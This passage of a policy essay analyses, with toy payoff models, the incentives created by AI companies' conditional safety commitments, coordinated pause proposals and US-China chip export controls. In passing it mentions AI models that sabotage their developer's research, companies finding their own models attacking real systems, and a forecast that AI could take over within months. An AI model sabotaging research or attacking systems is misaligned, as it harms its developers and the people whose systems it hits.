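The careless company would usually prefer Anthropic to remain under its duty to delay, so it gains little by voiding the clause. It might gain more if it dislikes looking bad by comparison, or if it wants something that Anthropic's safeguards protect. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry include a condition that could reward the second motive. Developers would secure their weights against the strongest plausible attackers that are not members of a credible safety regime, while members would not have to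 treat one another as threats. A state that wanted to steal weights could therefore face weaker defences if it joined in bad faith than if it stayed out. Requiring the regime to be credible offers some protection, since a regime that cannot check its members would presumably not qualify.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, described the company's position as a promise to match or exceed its competitors, provided that all of them were transparently acting responsibly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that matching the least responsible major rival was no comfort. This is unfair to the safeguards Anthropic would adopt under the second scenario, which arises only if every relevant competitor has a strong case for safety. Anthropic also promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse in all circumstances. But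 Mowshowitz is right that whether the promise to delay applies depends on the least responsible company.

Competitors also affect Anthropic's duties through its risk reports. If it judges the risk from AI across the industry to be high, it can still justify going ahead partly through *marginal risk analysis*, the argument that its own systems add relatively little to a danger others would create anyway. It must then publish what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards, explain how this affected its decision, and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, both the board and the company's oversight trust must approve the report.

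When competitors are more careless, Anthropic's own contribution to the risk looks smaller, which strengthens its case for proceeding. This doesn't reward the competitors for being careless, but it would tempt Anthropic to overstate the danger they pose, since Anthropic would be the one assessing them and a bleak assessment would help it release a model. Requiring a second body to approve the report is a sensible response, though both bodies would still depend heavily on evidence Anthropic had gathered.

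### Copying a better safeguard

The third scenario is the only one in which a single competitor's good conduct creates a duty for Anthropic, whatever the others do. Williams and Freund think it supports a "race to the top" and want other companies to make the same promise. Whether the promise encourages a competitor to publish a safeguard depends on what that competitor gains or loses when Anthropic copies the safeguard.

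If Anthropic copies a competitor's published safeguard, the competitor loses a, the commercial advantage of being the only company with the safeguard, and gains b, the benefit of facing less danger from Anthropic's models. Anthropic might copy a useful published safeguard anyway, so the clause matters only to the extent that it makes copying more likely. If it raises that chance from 50 to 80 percent, it adds 0.3 × (a − b) to the competitor's gain from keeping the safeguard secret.

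Customers would notice a filter that stops dangerous requests while blocking fewer legitimate ones, so a might be 2 and b only 0.5, and the clause would add 0.45 to the reward for secrecy. They would hardly notice a method of catching AI models that sabotage their developer's research, but a disaster at Anthropic could harm everyone, so a might be 0.2 and b 1.5, and the clause would add 0.39 to the reward for publishing. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the clause may work best for safeguards with little commercial value, which companies may also be slowest to develop on their own.

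A competitor can publish the results of a safeguard and keep the method secret. It then gets credit for the safeguard, while Anthropic may be unable to adopt it at comparable cost, in which case Anthropic has no duty to try. The effect is probably modest, since Anthropic promises only a significant effort and need not delay a model.

### Clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI included a competitor clause in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. If another frontier developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other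 developer's. OpenAI began revising the framework in 2026, so these terms may change.

Like Anthropic's old clause, OpenAI's starts from strong safeguards, so they stay in place when OpenAI is uncertain about a competitor. Its trigger is also easier to verify than the one in Anthropic's current clause, because outsiders can test a released model, whereas Anthropic has to predict what its competitors will "soon develop". The clause should slightly narrow the incentive gap, because a careless competitor gains less if OpenAI can respond by cutting its own costs and delays. The exception is a rival that wants OpenAI's safeguards to be weaker, as in Anthropic's example of stolen weights.

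The weakness appears when several developers reason this way. Suppose a careless release raises the yearly chance of a severe attack to 4 percent, and three other developers then relax their safeguards, each adding half a percentage point. Each can plausibly call its own addition small, but together they raise the risk to 5.5 percent, an increase of more than a third. The rule that OpenAI must stay more protective than the other developer prevents a collapse in safeguards, but it would still let the whole industry settle at a level just above that of its least careful member. That is close to the outcome Anthropic gave as its reason for not pausing alone.

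Google DeepMind used looser wording in its 2025 framework. The company described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It gave no specific trigger and no minimum level of protection. This vagueness makes the condition hard for a competitor to exploit, but it also leaves competitors unsure what they would gain by being careful.

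### Broken promises and honest conditions

Most criticism of Anthropic's change concerns trust. Mowshowitz argues that people relied on the old promise and that breaking it makes future coordination harder, between companies and with governments. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the apparent firmness of the commitments to recruit people worried about safety and to dismiss critics.

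Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, partly supported these complaints. He wrote that staff had wide access to discussion of something like the new policy by January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic published it. He also conceded that many employees, including himself, had shown poor judgement in 2023 and 2024 by presenting the commitments as much firmer than they proved to be. But he considered the new policy a substantial improvement, because precise thresholds set years in advance had led the company to put its effort in the wrong places.

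These complaints affect how well the new conditions work, but they don't make the conditions perverse, because they don't show that a competitor gains from bad conduct. Suppose a competitor believes that Anthropic will keep its promise under the second scenario with probability b, and will otherwise proceed without the safeguards. Being careful is then worth 3b to the competitor and being careless is worth 1, a difference of 1 − 3b in favor of carelessness. If its confidence falls from 60 to 30 percent, the difference rises from −0.8 to +0.1, and the promise no longer deters carelessness.

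Another objection is that a condition frees the company that made the pledge, which would be a problem even if no competitor gained anything. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, since breaking its old, explicit pledge would have drawn public scrutiny and possibly government action. They are less concerned than some critics because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

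The perverse-reward argument counts partly in Anthropic's favour. Williams and Freund explain that the company said its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because this could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The previous section's calculation supports this. Dropping those requirements removes the disincentive, but also much of the threshold's purpose.

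Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Many of those companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's, and retreating will damage their reputations less if Anthropic has retreated first. Because that would make retreat more tempting, this is the most serious incentive-based objection to the change. But the objection arises from Anthropic's example and would apply even without Appendix A.

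Mowshowitz, like Williams and Freund, accepts a version of the main defence, that an honest condition is better than a promise the company will break. Williams and Freund see three options: keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time comes, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last. Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wants the company held accountable for making the promise.

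The defence is convincing with regard to competitors. The promise would not have restrained a competitor that already expected Anthropic to break it, and that competitor can at least learn from an honest condition what might influence Anthropic. The defence is less convincing as a reason for choosing these particular conditions. Williams and Freund reject the second option because it would tempt Anthropic to understate its marginal risk, but the new policy also lets the company justify itself by marginal risk. Anthropic could also have made firmer promises honestly. Williams and Freund suggest two that no competitor could void: a minimum level of staffing or investment for safety goals, or board approval before the company deploys models above a certain capability.

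They also argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. The company has since moved in that direction. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that Anthropic plans a policy framework on the speed of AI research, and Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in his November essay.

Anthropic has also shown that it will sometimes hold back without having promised to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit error publicly if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, and it is too early to say whether this pause will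 qualify. The pause is evidence against the view that Anthropic would never stop on its own. But a competitor deciding in October whether to hold back could not have counted on it, because Anthropic had promised only to consider such a pause.

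## Pauses that take effect only if rivals also stop

In its competitor clause, Anthropic makes no promise for the case in which several developers reach a dangerous capability together and one of them is careless. A *coordinated pause*, in which the leading developers all stop together, could cover that case, because none of them would fall behind by stopping. Anthropic offered to join one in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, an essay about AI systems that help to build their successors. The essay argued that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Anthropic wrote that it expected that it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if others at or near the frontier did the same and developers had a way to verify that others had stopped.

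Anthropic said only what it expected to do if the means of verification existed and competitors stopped, and neither condition held in June. This is weaker than Lawfare's reading, which was that a market leader had declared itself ready to halt work on its most lucrative products. The essay also said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it specified none of these. A drafter has to settle those three points, as well as who must join and what work stops.

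### Five choices in designing a pause

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project a week after the employees' petition in July, answers all five. In its simplest proposal, the US government orders frontier developers to spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside customers, and auditors inside each company check that they do. This leaves no computing power for training stronger models until the government has rules under which training can resume.

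If two developers each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep their word without ever stopping. They need a shared trigger, such as a date or an outside tester's finding. The AI Futures Project would begin aggressive pacing at roughly the point where companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point run from 2027 to 2030. They acknowledge that AI may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees it has reached that point. Under a shared capability trigger, unlike the company triggers described earlier, a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model does not stop alone, so it has less to lose by looking.

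Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause needs several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each additional lab whose consent is required makes agreement less likely. If five labs each have an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is only 33 percent. The chance that at least four agree is 74 percent, but the pause may then have to continue while one lab keeps racing.

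The AI Futures Project would start a pause with American companies, which the US government can bind without China's consent. It puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted. It says much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from *distillation* (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), so an American halt would slow Chinese developers too.

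Another proposal would bind only the leading lab. Willison (2026) quoted the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who proposed that the lab with the top-ranked model stop using it for frontier research while everyone else gets access to it. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. But a lab in second place could use the leader's model to build a better one, and would then have to stop using that new model for frontier research. Every lab would want to be a close second, or to keep its best model out of the rankings. Howard opposes slowing AI down and aimed the proposal at labs that say they favour doing so.

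Deciding which work must stop is difficult. If developers were ordered to serve only outside customers, their engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run, and a developer could have a customer generate training data and sell it back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid developers to buy AI-generated data or to train on customers' data. A milder version reserves at least 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research that developers must publish, leaving at most 5 percent for improving capabilities. Developers would have less reason to pass off capabilities research as safety research, because publishing it would give competitors the results for free. A third version lets training continue, but developers must wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research.

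The group would eventually like the release condition to be a limit on risk. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company could advance as long as it stayed under the limit. The group's example is 1 percent a month, which it concedes is "enormously high". The government could relax the limit if China sped up and tighten it if China adopted similar rules, which would turn the limit into a matching pledge between states. Ending a long pause is itself dangerous, because developers may have accumulated many chips that they could not use for training, and they could use them all at once if the agreement collapsed.

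Who decides whether companies are complying depends on who has the authority to impose the pause. Companies could start a voluntary pause soonest, but any of them could leave. A US order would bind American holdouts but not Chinese ones. An international agreement could bind both, but the two governments would first have to agree on auditors. The AI Futures Project thinks such an agreement could gain years or even decades, compared with about one year for a domestic pause. The kind of rule also affects how much power the enforcer gets. A limit on computing shares applies to every company equally, while a risk assessment gives a hostile government room to punish a company it dislikes.

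### Where racing starts to pay

In practice, matching pauses take time to negotiate and leave some developers out, and both problems can make racing advantageous. Rivals would have little reason to race beforehand if a pause began everywhere at once.

If the leader stops first, a laggard gains ground for as long as the leader waits for the others. Limiting the agreement to developers at or near the frontier has a similar effect, because a developer six months behind can keep racing until it catches up and then join as an equal. This limit may be the only way to recruit a laggard that would refuse to freeze in second place, but it also gives a developer just inside the boundary a reason to appear weaker than it is.

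A requirement that everyone join gives each developer a veto, which it can use to demand concessions. Suppose three developers each value a joint pause at 3 and a race at 1, as in the running example, and two have signed. The third gets 3 if it signs at once. If it demands a concession worth 1 to it, such as permission to finish a model it has already begun, it gets 4 if the others give in and 1 if the deal collapses. Holding out is therefore the better choice if the chance that they give in is above two-thirds. The others have good reason to give in if the concession leaves each of them worse off by less than 2, which is what each would lose without a deal. All three can reason this way, so each would like to be the last to sign. Some holdouts will have a real grievance, like the earlier laggard that valued a joint pause at only 0.5, and the others can't easily tell such a developer from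 one that would have signed without a concession.

Announcing a start date encourages developers to hurry. The AI Futures Project worries that they would generate training data before a pause and use it afterwards. Suppose a developer plans four months of data generation and then three months of training, and the government announces a three-month pause that begins in two months. If the developer carries on as planned, it finishes in month ten instead of month seven. If it doubles its data generation by diverting computing power from customers, it has all its data when the pause begins, starts training the day the pause ends and finishes in month eight. Hurrying cuts the delay from three months to one and gains the developer two months on any rival that didn't hurry. Before the announcement, the developer may not have thought the extra speed worth the lost sales.

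A company that doubts its rivals will stop risks little by promising to stop if they do. Suppose a company would lose 10 units of profit by pausing and gain 0.5 by looking responsible. If it thinks there is a 2 percent chance that its rivals will stop, the expected loss from promising to join them is 0.2, so it will promise even if it strongly opposes a pause. At a 50 percent chance the expected loss is 5, and only a company that wants the pause, or at least minds it much less, will promise. Rivals therefore learn almost nothing from such a pledge until it becomes plausible that the other companies will stop.

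A company that made the pledge only for appearances would also not want the condition to become plausible. Anthropic's promise in June that its institute would help build the means of verification is therefore a better test of its sincerity than the conditional offer, because outsiders can see whether the work gets done. A commenter in *When AI builds itself Anthropic Institute linkpost*, an online discussion of the essay, suggested a more expensive test. Anthropic could promise that anyone who gave it $100 billion within a week could sue if it broke or changed its safety policy within five years. The figure is fanciful, but the proposal applies Schelling's idea that a promise means more when someone else can enforce it.

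### The pledges of July and September

The employees' July petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked only for the tools to pace automated AI development. It did not call for a pause or commit anyone to slowing down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. If the race is a stag hunt, that common knowledge is useful even if nobody promises to slow down. Schulman also wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

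Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition within hours. By early September both had disclosed temporary training pauses, which some people in the industry credited to the petition. Each company had just discovered its own models attacking real systems and had reason enough to stop, so its pause was not necessarily a response to its rival's. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step and asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" in place of ad hoc decisions.

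In his September essay, Amodei sorted forms of restraint by who has to agree to them. Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators without waiting for others to agree. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, some of which would need government support for legal reasons. Democratic governments would also seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei didn't insist on that order. He hoped for an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels.

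Berkowitz (2026) recounted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that support came within nine hours. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI division, wrote that "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Those details include all five choices above, so competitors could learn little from the three endorsements about when any of these companies would stop.

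David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their calls for pacing would prove to be a bid for favourable regulation or an election-season ploy. That isn't quite fair, because a company can sincerely want a joint pause and still lose by pausing alone, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But Sacks had identified the main weakness of the conditional pledges, which had so far required the companies to give up almost nothing.

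### Who should move first

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project that the United States should pause AI R&D first, as soon as possible, to buy time and show China it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks a domestic slowdown can't be enough because making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also called for a pause in November, until alignment and security are in much better shape. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

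Lifland's plan gives China a reason to prolong the talks, since China gains ground while they last. The US can limit that gain by threatening to end the pause, if China believes the threat. The plan therefore depends on the group's estimate that China would need a year to catch up. If the true figure were four months, the US would have to abandon the pause before negotiators had made much progress.

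In its June essay, Anthropic favoured coordination first. It argued that a lab pausing alone would change which company was in front without starting the wider deliberation that is missing, and that everyone could be less safe if a slowdown let the least cautious developers catch up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrated the argument with invented numbers. The commenter reasoned that if AI has an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and 60 percent when someone else does, stopping alone is a bad bet.

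These numbers hold only if Anthropic's own speed has no effect on how careful others are. Mowshowitz disputes this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Anthropic hopes that its good practices will spread to competitors, and Amodei concedes that staying ahead for this purpose also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. If a pause by Anthropic eased the pressure on the others enough to raise their chance of success from 60 percent to more than 80, stopping would become the better bet. Nobody has measured that effect, and the models described earlier differ on whether rivals slow down when a leader does.

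Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His view of pausing is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's offer in June to pause temporarily if others did. The offer also allowed for slowing down, so Anthropic hasn't withdrawn it, but a competitor should now expect the company to slow down rather than pause.

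Others reject any slowdown that might endanger the US lead. President Trump played down calls to intervene and said "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would give up the competitive edge over China and that AI companies can regulate themselves. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* objects on practical grounds, calling Anthropic's proposal an extremely complex arms-control process. Anthropic partly agrees, writing that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build.

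Chinese commentators see a slowdown as a way to preserve the American lead. In the state-run Global Times, Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." The newspaper's *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) added that the firms calling for restraint were still speeding up their work on computing power, new models and preparations to sell shares. The claim about selling shares was only partly right, since Altman had just said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

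Amodei's text supports the Chinese reading. He wrote that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, and he called for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. From Beijing, that looks like an invitation to stay second, and a matching pledge alone can't win over a laggard in that position. But Chinese officials haven't rejected cooperation. A foreign ministry spokesperson answered Amodei's essay by saying that all parties should work together on AI, and Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute whom Qi also quotes, called for coordination among major economies. So China might respond differently to an offer with other terms.

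### Six weeks in November

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) added that Anthropic would extend the delay if its progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory in January.

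This commitment differed from the one in June. The delay started without requiring anything of rivals, and they cannot end it by racing, although Anthropic alone judges whether it has made enough progress. The delay had also begun before the announcement, so rivals had no start date to beat.

The same essay introduced a waiting period, during which a new frontier model may not help to develop stronger ones. Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and Anthropic adopted 14 days as an experiment. Forecasters have estimated the effect of each measure:

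| Measure | Forecaster | Milestone | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
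| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland's figures are medians, and he thinks the first is slightly too low. That figure is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the January run can use whatever its staff and models have learned by then. The shorter waiting period does more because his estimate assumes that developers keep applying it as AI improves. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that its effect is still limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their agreement with Lifland doesn't independently confirm his estimates. Both sets of figures fall well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

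Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's figure of two to three days, because a company can lose six weeks of sales from its best model while hardly changing when dangerous capabilities arrive. The delay is tiny as a safety measure, but its value as a signal depends on what it cost Anthropic, which could be much larger than the safety effect suggests.

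How much a rival should learn from an announced delay depends on how likely a company with no intention of pausing would have been to announce one too. Suppose a competitor thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Anthropic would keep a promise to match its restraint, and that a sincere Anthropic would announce a delay 90 percent of the time. If an insincere Anthropic would do so 60 percent of the time, perhaps because the delay suited its schedule, the announcement raises the competitor's confidence to only 39 percent. If an insincere Anthropic would do so just 10 percent of the time, confidence rises to 79 percent.

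Even the smaller increase could matter. With the payoffs in the running example, a matching promise works on a rival that thinks the pledger is more than one-third likely to keep it, and the announcement has moved this competitor from just below that threshold to just above it. A rival that began at 10 percent would reach only 14 percent and keep racing. A short delay can therefore persuade a competitor that already nearly trusted Anthropic, but it will do little to persuade the analysts who told the Global Times that no company would ever slow down.

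Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay simply suited Anthropic's schedule, since the company might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and been about to use its chips for the later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that using such a public statement as cover would invite whistleblowing. Embedded evaluators could settle the question by reporting how Anthropic used its chips in November and December and whether it had planned to use them for pretraining.

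More evidence will come in January. If Anthropic publishes the standard of security and alignment it requires, then waits past January because it hasn't met that standard, the delay will be a sacrifice and not just a convenient gap in the schedule. If it starts the run on the first possible date and never says what improved, competitors will have reason to discount its next announcement.

Whether the signal worked depends on what rivals do. The best evidence would be a competitor postponing a training run scheduled before November 30, without having had an incident that explains the delay. A slowdown at OpenAI to fix its own security would not be evidence of Anthropic's influence, for the same reason that the summer's two pauses weren't. Lifland also hopes to show China that the US is serious. The test of that would be a change in what Chinese developers or officials offer, and a company's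 six-week delay is weak evidence about a government that has just refused to slow down.

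## Relief from export controls in return for conduct

If China won't accept a pacing deal that keeps it in second place, the United States would have to change the terms, and the obvious thing to bargain with is computing power. The US government decides whether American companies may sell their best AI chips to China, so it could loosen its controls in return for restraint or tighten them if China refused. It has loosened and tightened them several times since early 2025, though mostly in disputes over trade and smuggling.

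### What the controls restrict

A company that wants to sell a chip above a set level of performance to a Chinese buyer must apply for a license from the US Commerce Department, which can refuse. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes October 2022 as the decisive shift, when the department restricted advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and related technical support. The department added restrictions in 2023 and 2024.

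Nvidia responded by designing a weaker chip for the Chinese market, the H800, that stayed within the limits. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models. When the US restricted the H800 too, Nvidia designed the still weaker H20 to meet the new limits.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also use data centres outside China to rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 renting would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power and smuggling another 7 percent.

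### What each side gave, and for what

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, which in practice stopped sales. The Star's *The China trade deal can’t go soft on chips* (2025) reported that the US had apparently agreed to lift some recent controls at trade talks in London in June, though the details were unclear. In July the administration said it would allow sales again, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that this was part of a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. His statement is good evidence of an exchange because he was the official in charge.

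In return for the licences, Nvidia would give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, according to press reports cited in Transformer's *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again*. The arrangement required nothing of China. President Trump also played down the concession, calling the H20 an old chip that China already had, in a clip played on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. Transformer disagreed, citing a report in The Economist that a shortage of chips for running AI models was limiting the growth of China's AI industry.

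In late September 2025 the US extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, a change known as the affiliates rule. Ten days later China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, cars and weapons. On October 30 each government suspended its measure in explicit exchange for the other's, in a deal that did not cover American AI chips. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) calls this a freeze-for-freeze agreement.

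China also suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US. It had imposed the ban in December 2024 in retaliation for new chip curbs, according to The Straits Times. The ban may have helped China win tariff relief, but the truce left the chip curbs in place.

About six weeks later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, with the US taking 25 percent of the revenue. A January 2026 rule replaced the presumption that officials would refuse such sales with case-by-case review for eligible buyers, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) explains. Exporters and buyers must meet conditions that include independent testing of the chips in the US and screening of customers, but none of the conditions depends on how the Chinese government develops AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) could identify nothing that Trump had received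 from China in return, and saw little logic in keeping chips out of the October talks only to approve their sale afterwards. The two leaders may have had a private understanding, but no public document makes the H200 sales a reward for Chinese restraint.

The US tightened its controls again on November 16, 2026. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where the US sees a high risk of diversion to China. Overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions. This conditional threat is aimed at data centre operators, and the reported terms offer Beijing no way to lift the restrictions by changing its own conduct.

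China vowed "necessary measures" (Stan, 2026, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*). A week before the rule, it had extended its pause on the rare-earth controls by two months (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). On November 24, China also extended the suspension of the minerals ban, which was due to expire three days later.

In the days between, Trump had persuaded Nvidia to reinstate Jensen Huang, a leading advocate of chip sales to China, as chief executive. The Straits Times found no evidence that the events were connected, although together they look like a bargain. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told the newspaper that China had probably planned the extension before Huang's return but may have announced it early to send Trump a message. The extension also made the minerals suspension expire on January 10, the same day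 as other parts of the truce.

### What a new restriction can earn

Suppose a new export restriction would do the government imposing it 2 units of harm, through lost sales and strained relations, and there is a 50 percent chance that the other side would offer relief worth 5 units to end it. The government would gain 0.5 × 5 − 2 = 0.5 units on average, so the restriction is worth imposing. It is no longer worth imposing if the chance of relief falls below 40 percent, which is the harm divided by the value of the relief.

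The calculation assumes that a government gets relief only by starting a restriction. If it had a 20 percent chance of the same relief anyway, the restriction would raise that chance by only 30 percentage points, and the government would lose 0.5 by starting it. Allowing H200 exports without asking for anything in return wastes whatever leverage the chips provide, but it also gives China less reason to invent a new restriction than offering relief in exchange for removing one would.

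A suspended restriction is easier to bring back than a repealed one because the government has already written the rules and trained the officials. The burden of reviving it might be 0.5 instead of 2, which would make revival worthwhile at any chance of relief above 10 percent. China has only suspended its minerals ban, and the US likewise only suspended the affiliates rule. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American move on chips goes further. However, repeatedly extending a suspension can weaken the threat to revive the restriction if the other side comes to expect extensions. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* thought that Washington's 90-day tariff pauses were losing their credibility as leverage for this or a similar reason.

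A government can discourage new restrictions by retaliating whenever it doesn't offer relief. In the example, if relief and retaliation are equally likely, a loss of 1 from retaliation reduces the other side's average gain from a new restriction to zero, and a larger loss makes the average negative.

The same reasoning applies to Washington. AsiaOne notes that Trump has threatened or imposed technology restrictions on China before high-level meetings. CNAS's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* (2025) describes export controls as changing from a narrow national security tool into a broader instrument of trade policy. If China thinks the US adopted a control to trade it away later, China's best response may be to adopt its own restriction and offer a swap. The October 2025 truce was a swap of this kind, and it left both governments roughly where they had been in early September.

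### Whether one concession invites the next demand

The usual objection to trading away export controls is that granting relief once raises the rival's estimate of the chance that it will get relief again. If the H20 reversal raised China's estimate from 30 to 50 percent, then in the example above, imposing a new restriction went from an expected loss of 0.5 for China to an expected gain of 0.5.

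Some of the record fits this. China announced its broadest rare-earth controls three months after the H20 reversal, and they helped it get the affiliates rule suspended. In December 2025, the administration paused plans to sanction China over the Salt Typhoon hacks, which may have exposed the phone data of nearly every American. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* attributes the pause to officials' fear of damaging the trade deal, so China did not need a new restriction to bring it about.

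But the rare-earth controls also came ten days after the affiliates rule, so China may have been retaliating rather than pressing an advantage. In November 2026, it could easily have pressed one by letting the minerals suspension lapse, which would have punished the US without any new announcement, but it didn't. The Straits Times suggests that Xi Jinping wants calm relations with the US before a leadership congress in 2027, so a new confrontation would hurt him more than usual. Relief has sometimes followed restrictions, but the record is too short to show how much each concession changed China's expectations.

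At the first US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Singer (2026) recounts this in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* and argues that the US should again reject any deal that trades chips for safety. He also reports that China has since begun to invest more in AI safety and that Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks. If China is doing this for its own protection, offering it chips in return would give it a reason to hold back until the chips arrived.

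The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* makes a different objection, that China has little willingness to make robust commitments on AI safety or to keep them. If so, the US would supply the chips and get nothing in return. The two objections call for different remedies, because better monitoring helps against a partner that breaks its word but not against one that delays useful safety work to win larger concessions.

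### North Korea and the Agreed Framework

The best-known precedent for rewarding a rival for halting a programme is the Agreed Framework, which the US and North Korea signed in October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon under international inspection, including a working reactor, two larger ones under construction and a plutonium extraction plant. In return, the US agreed to arrange two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making weapons, and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished.

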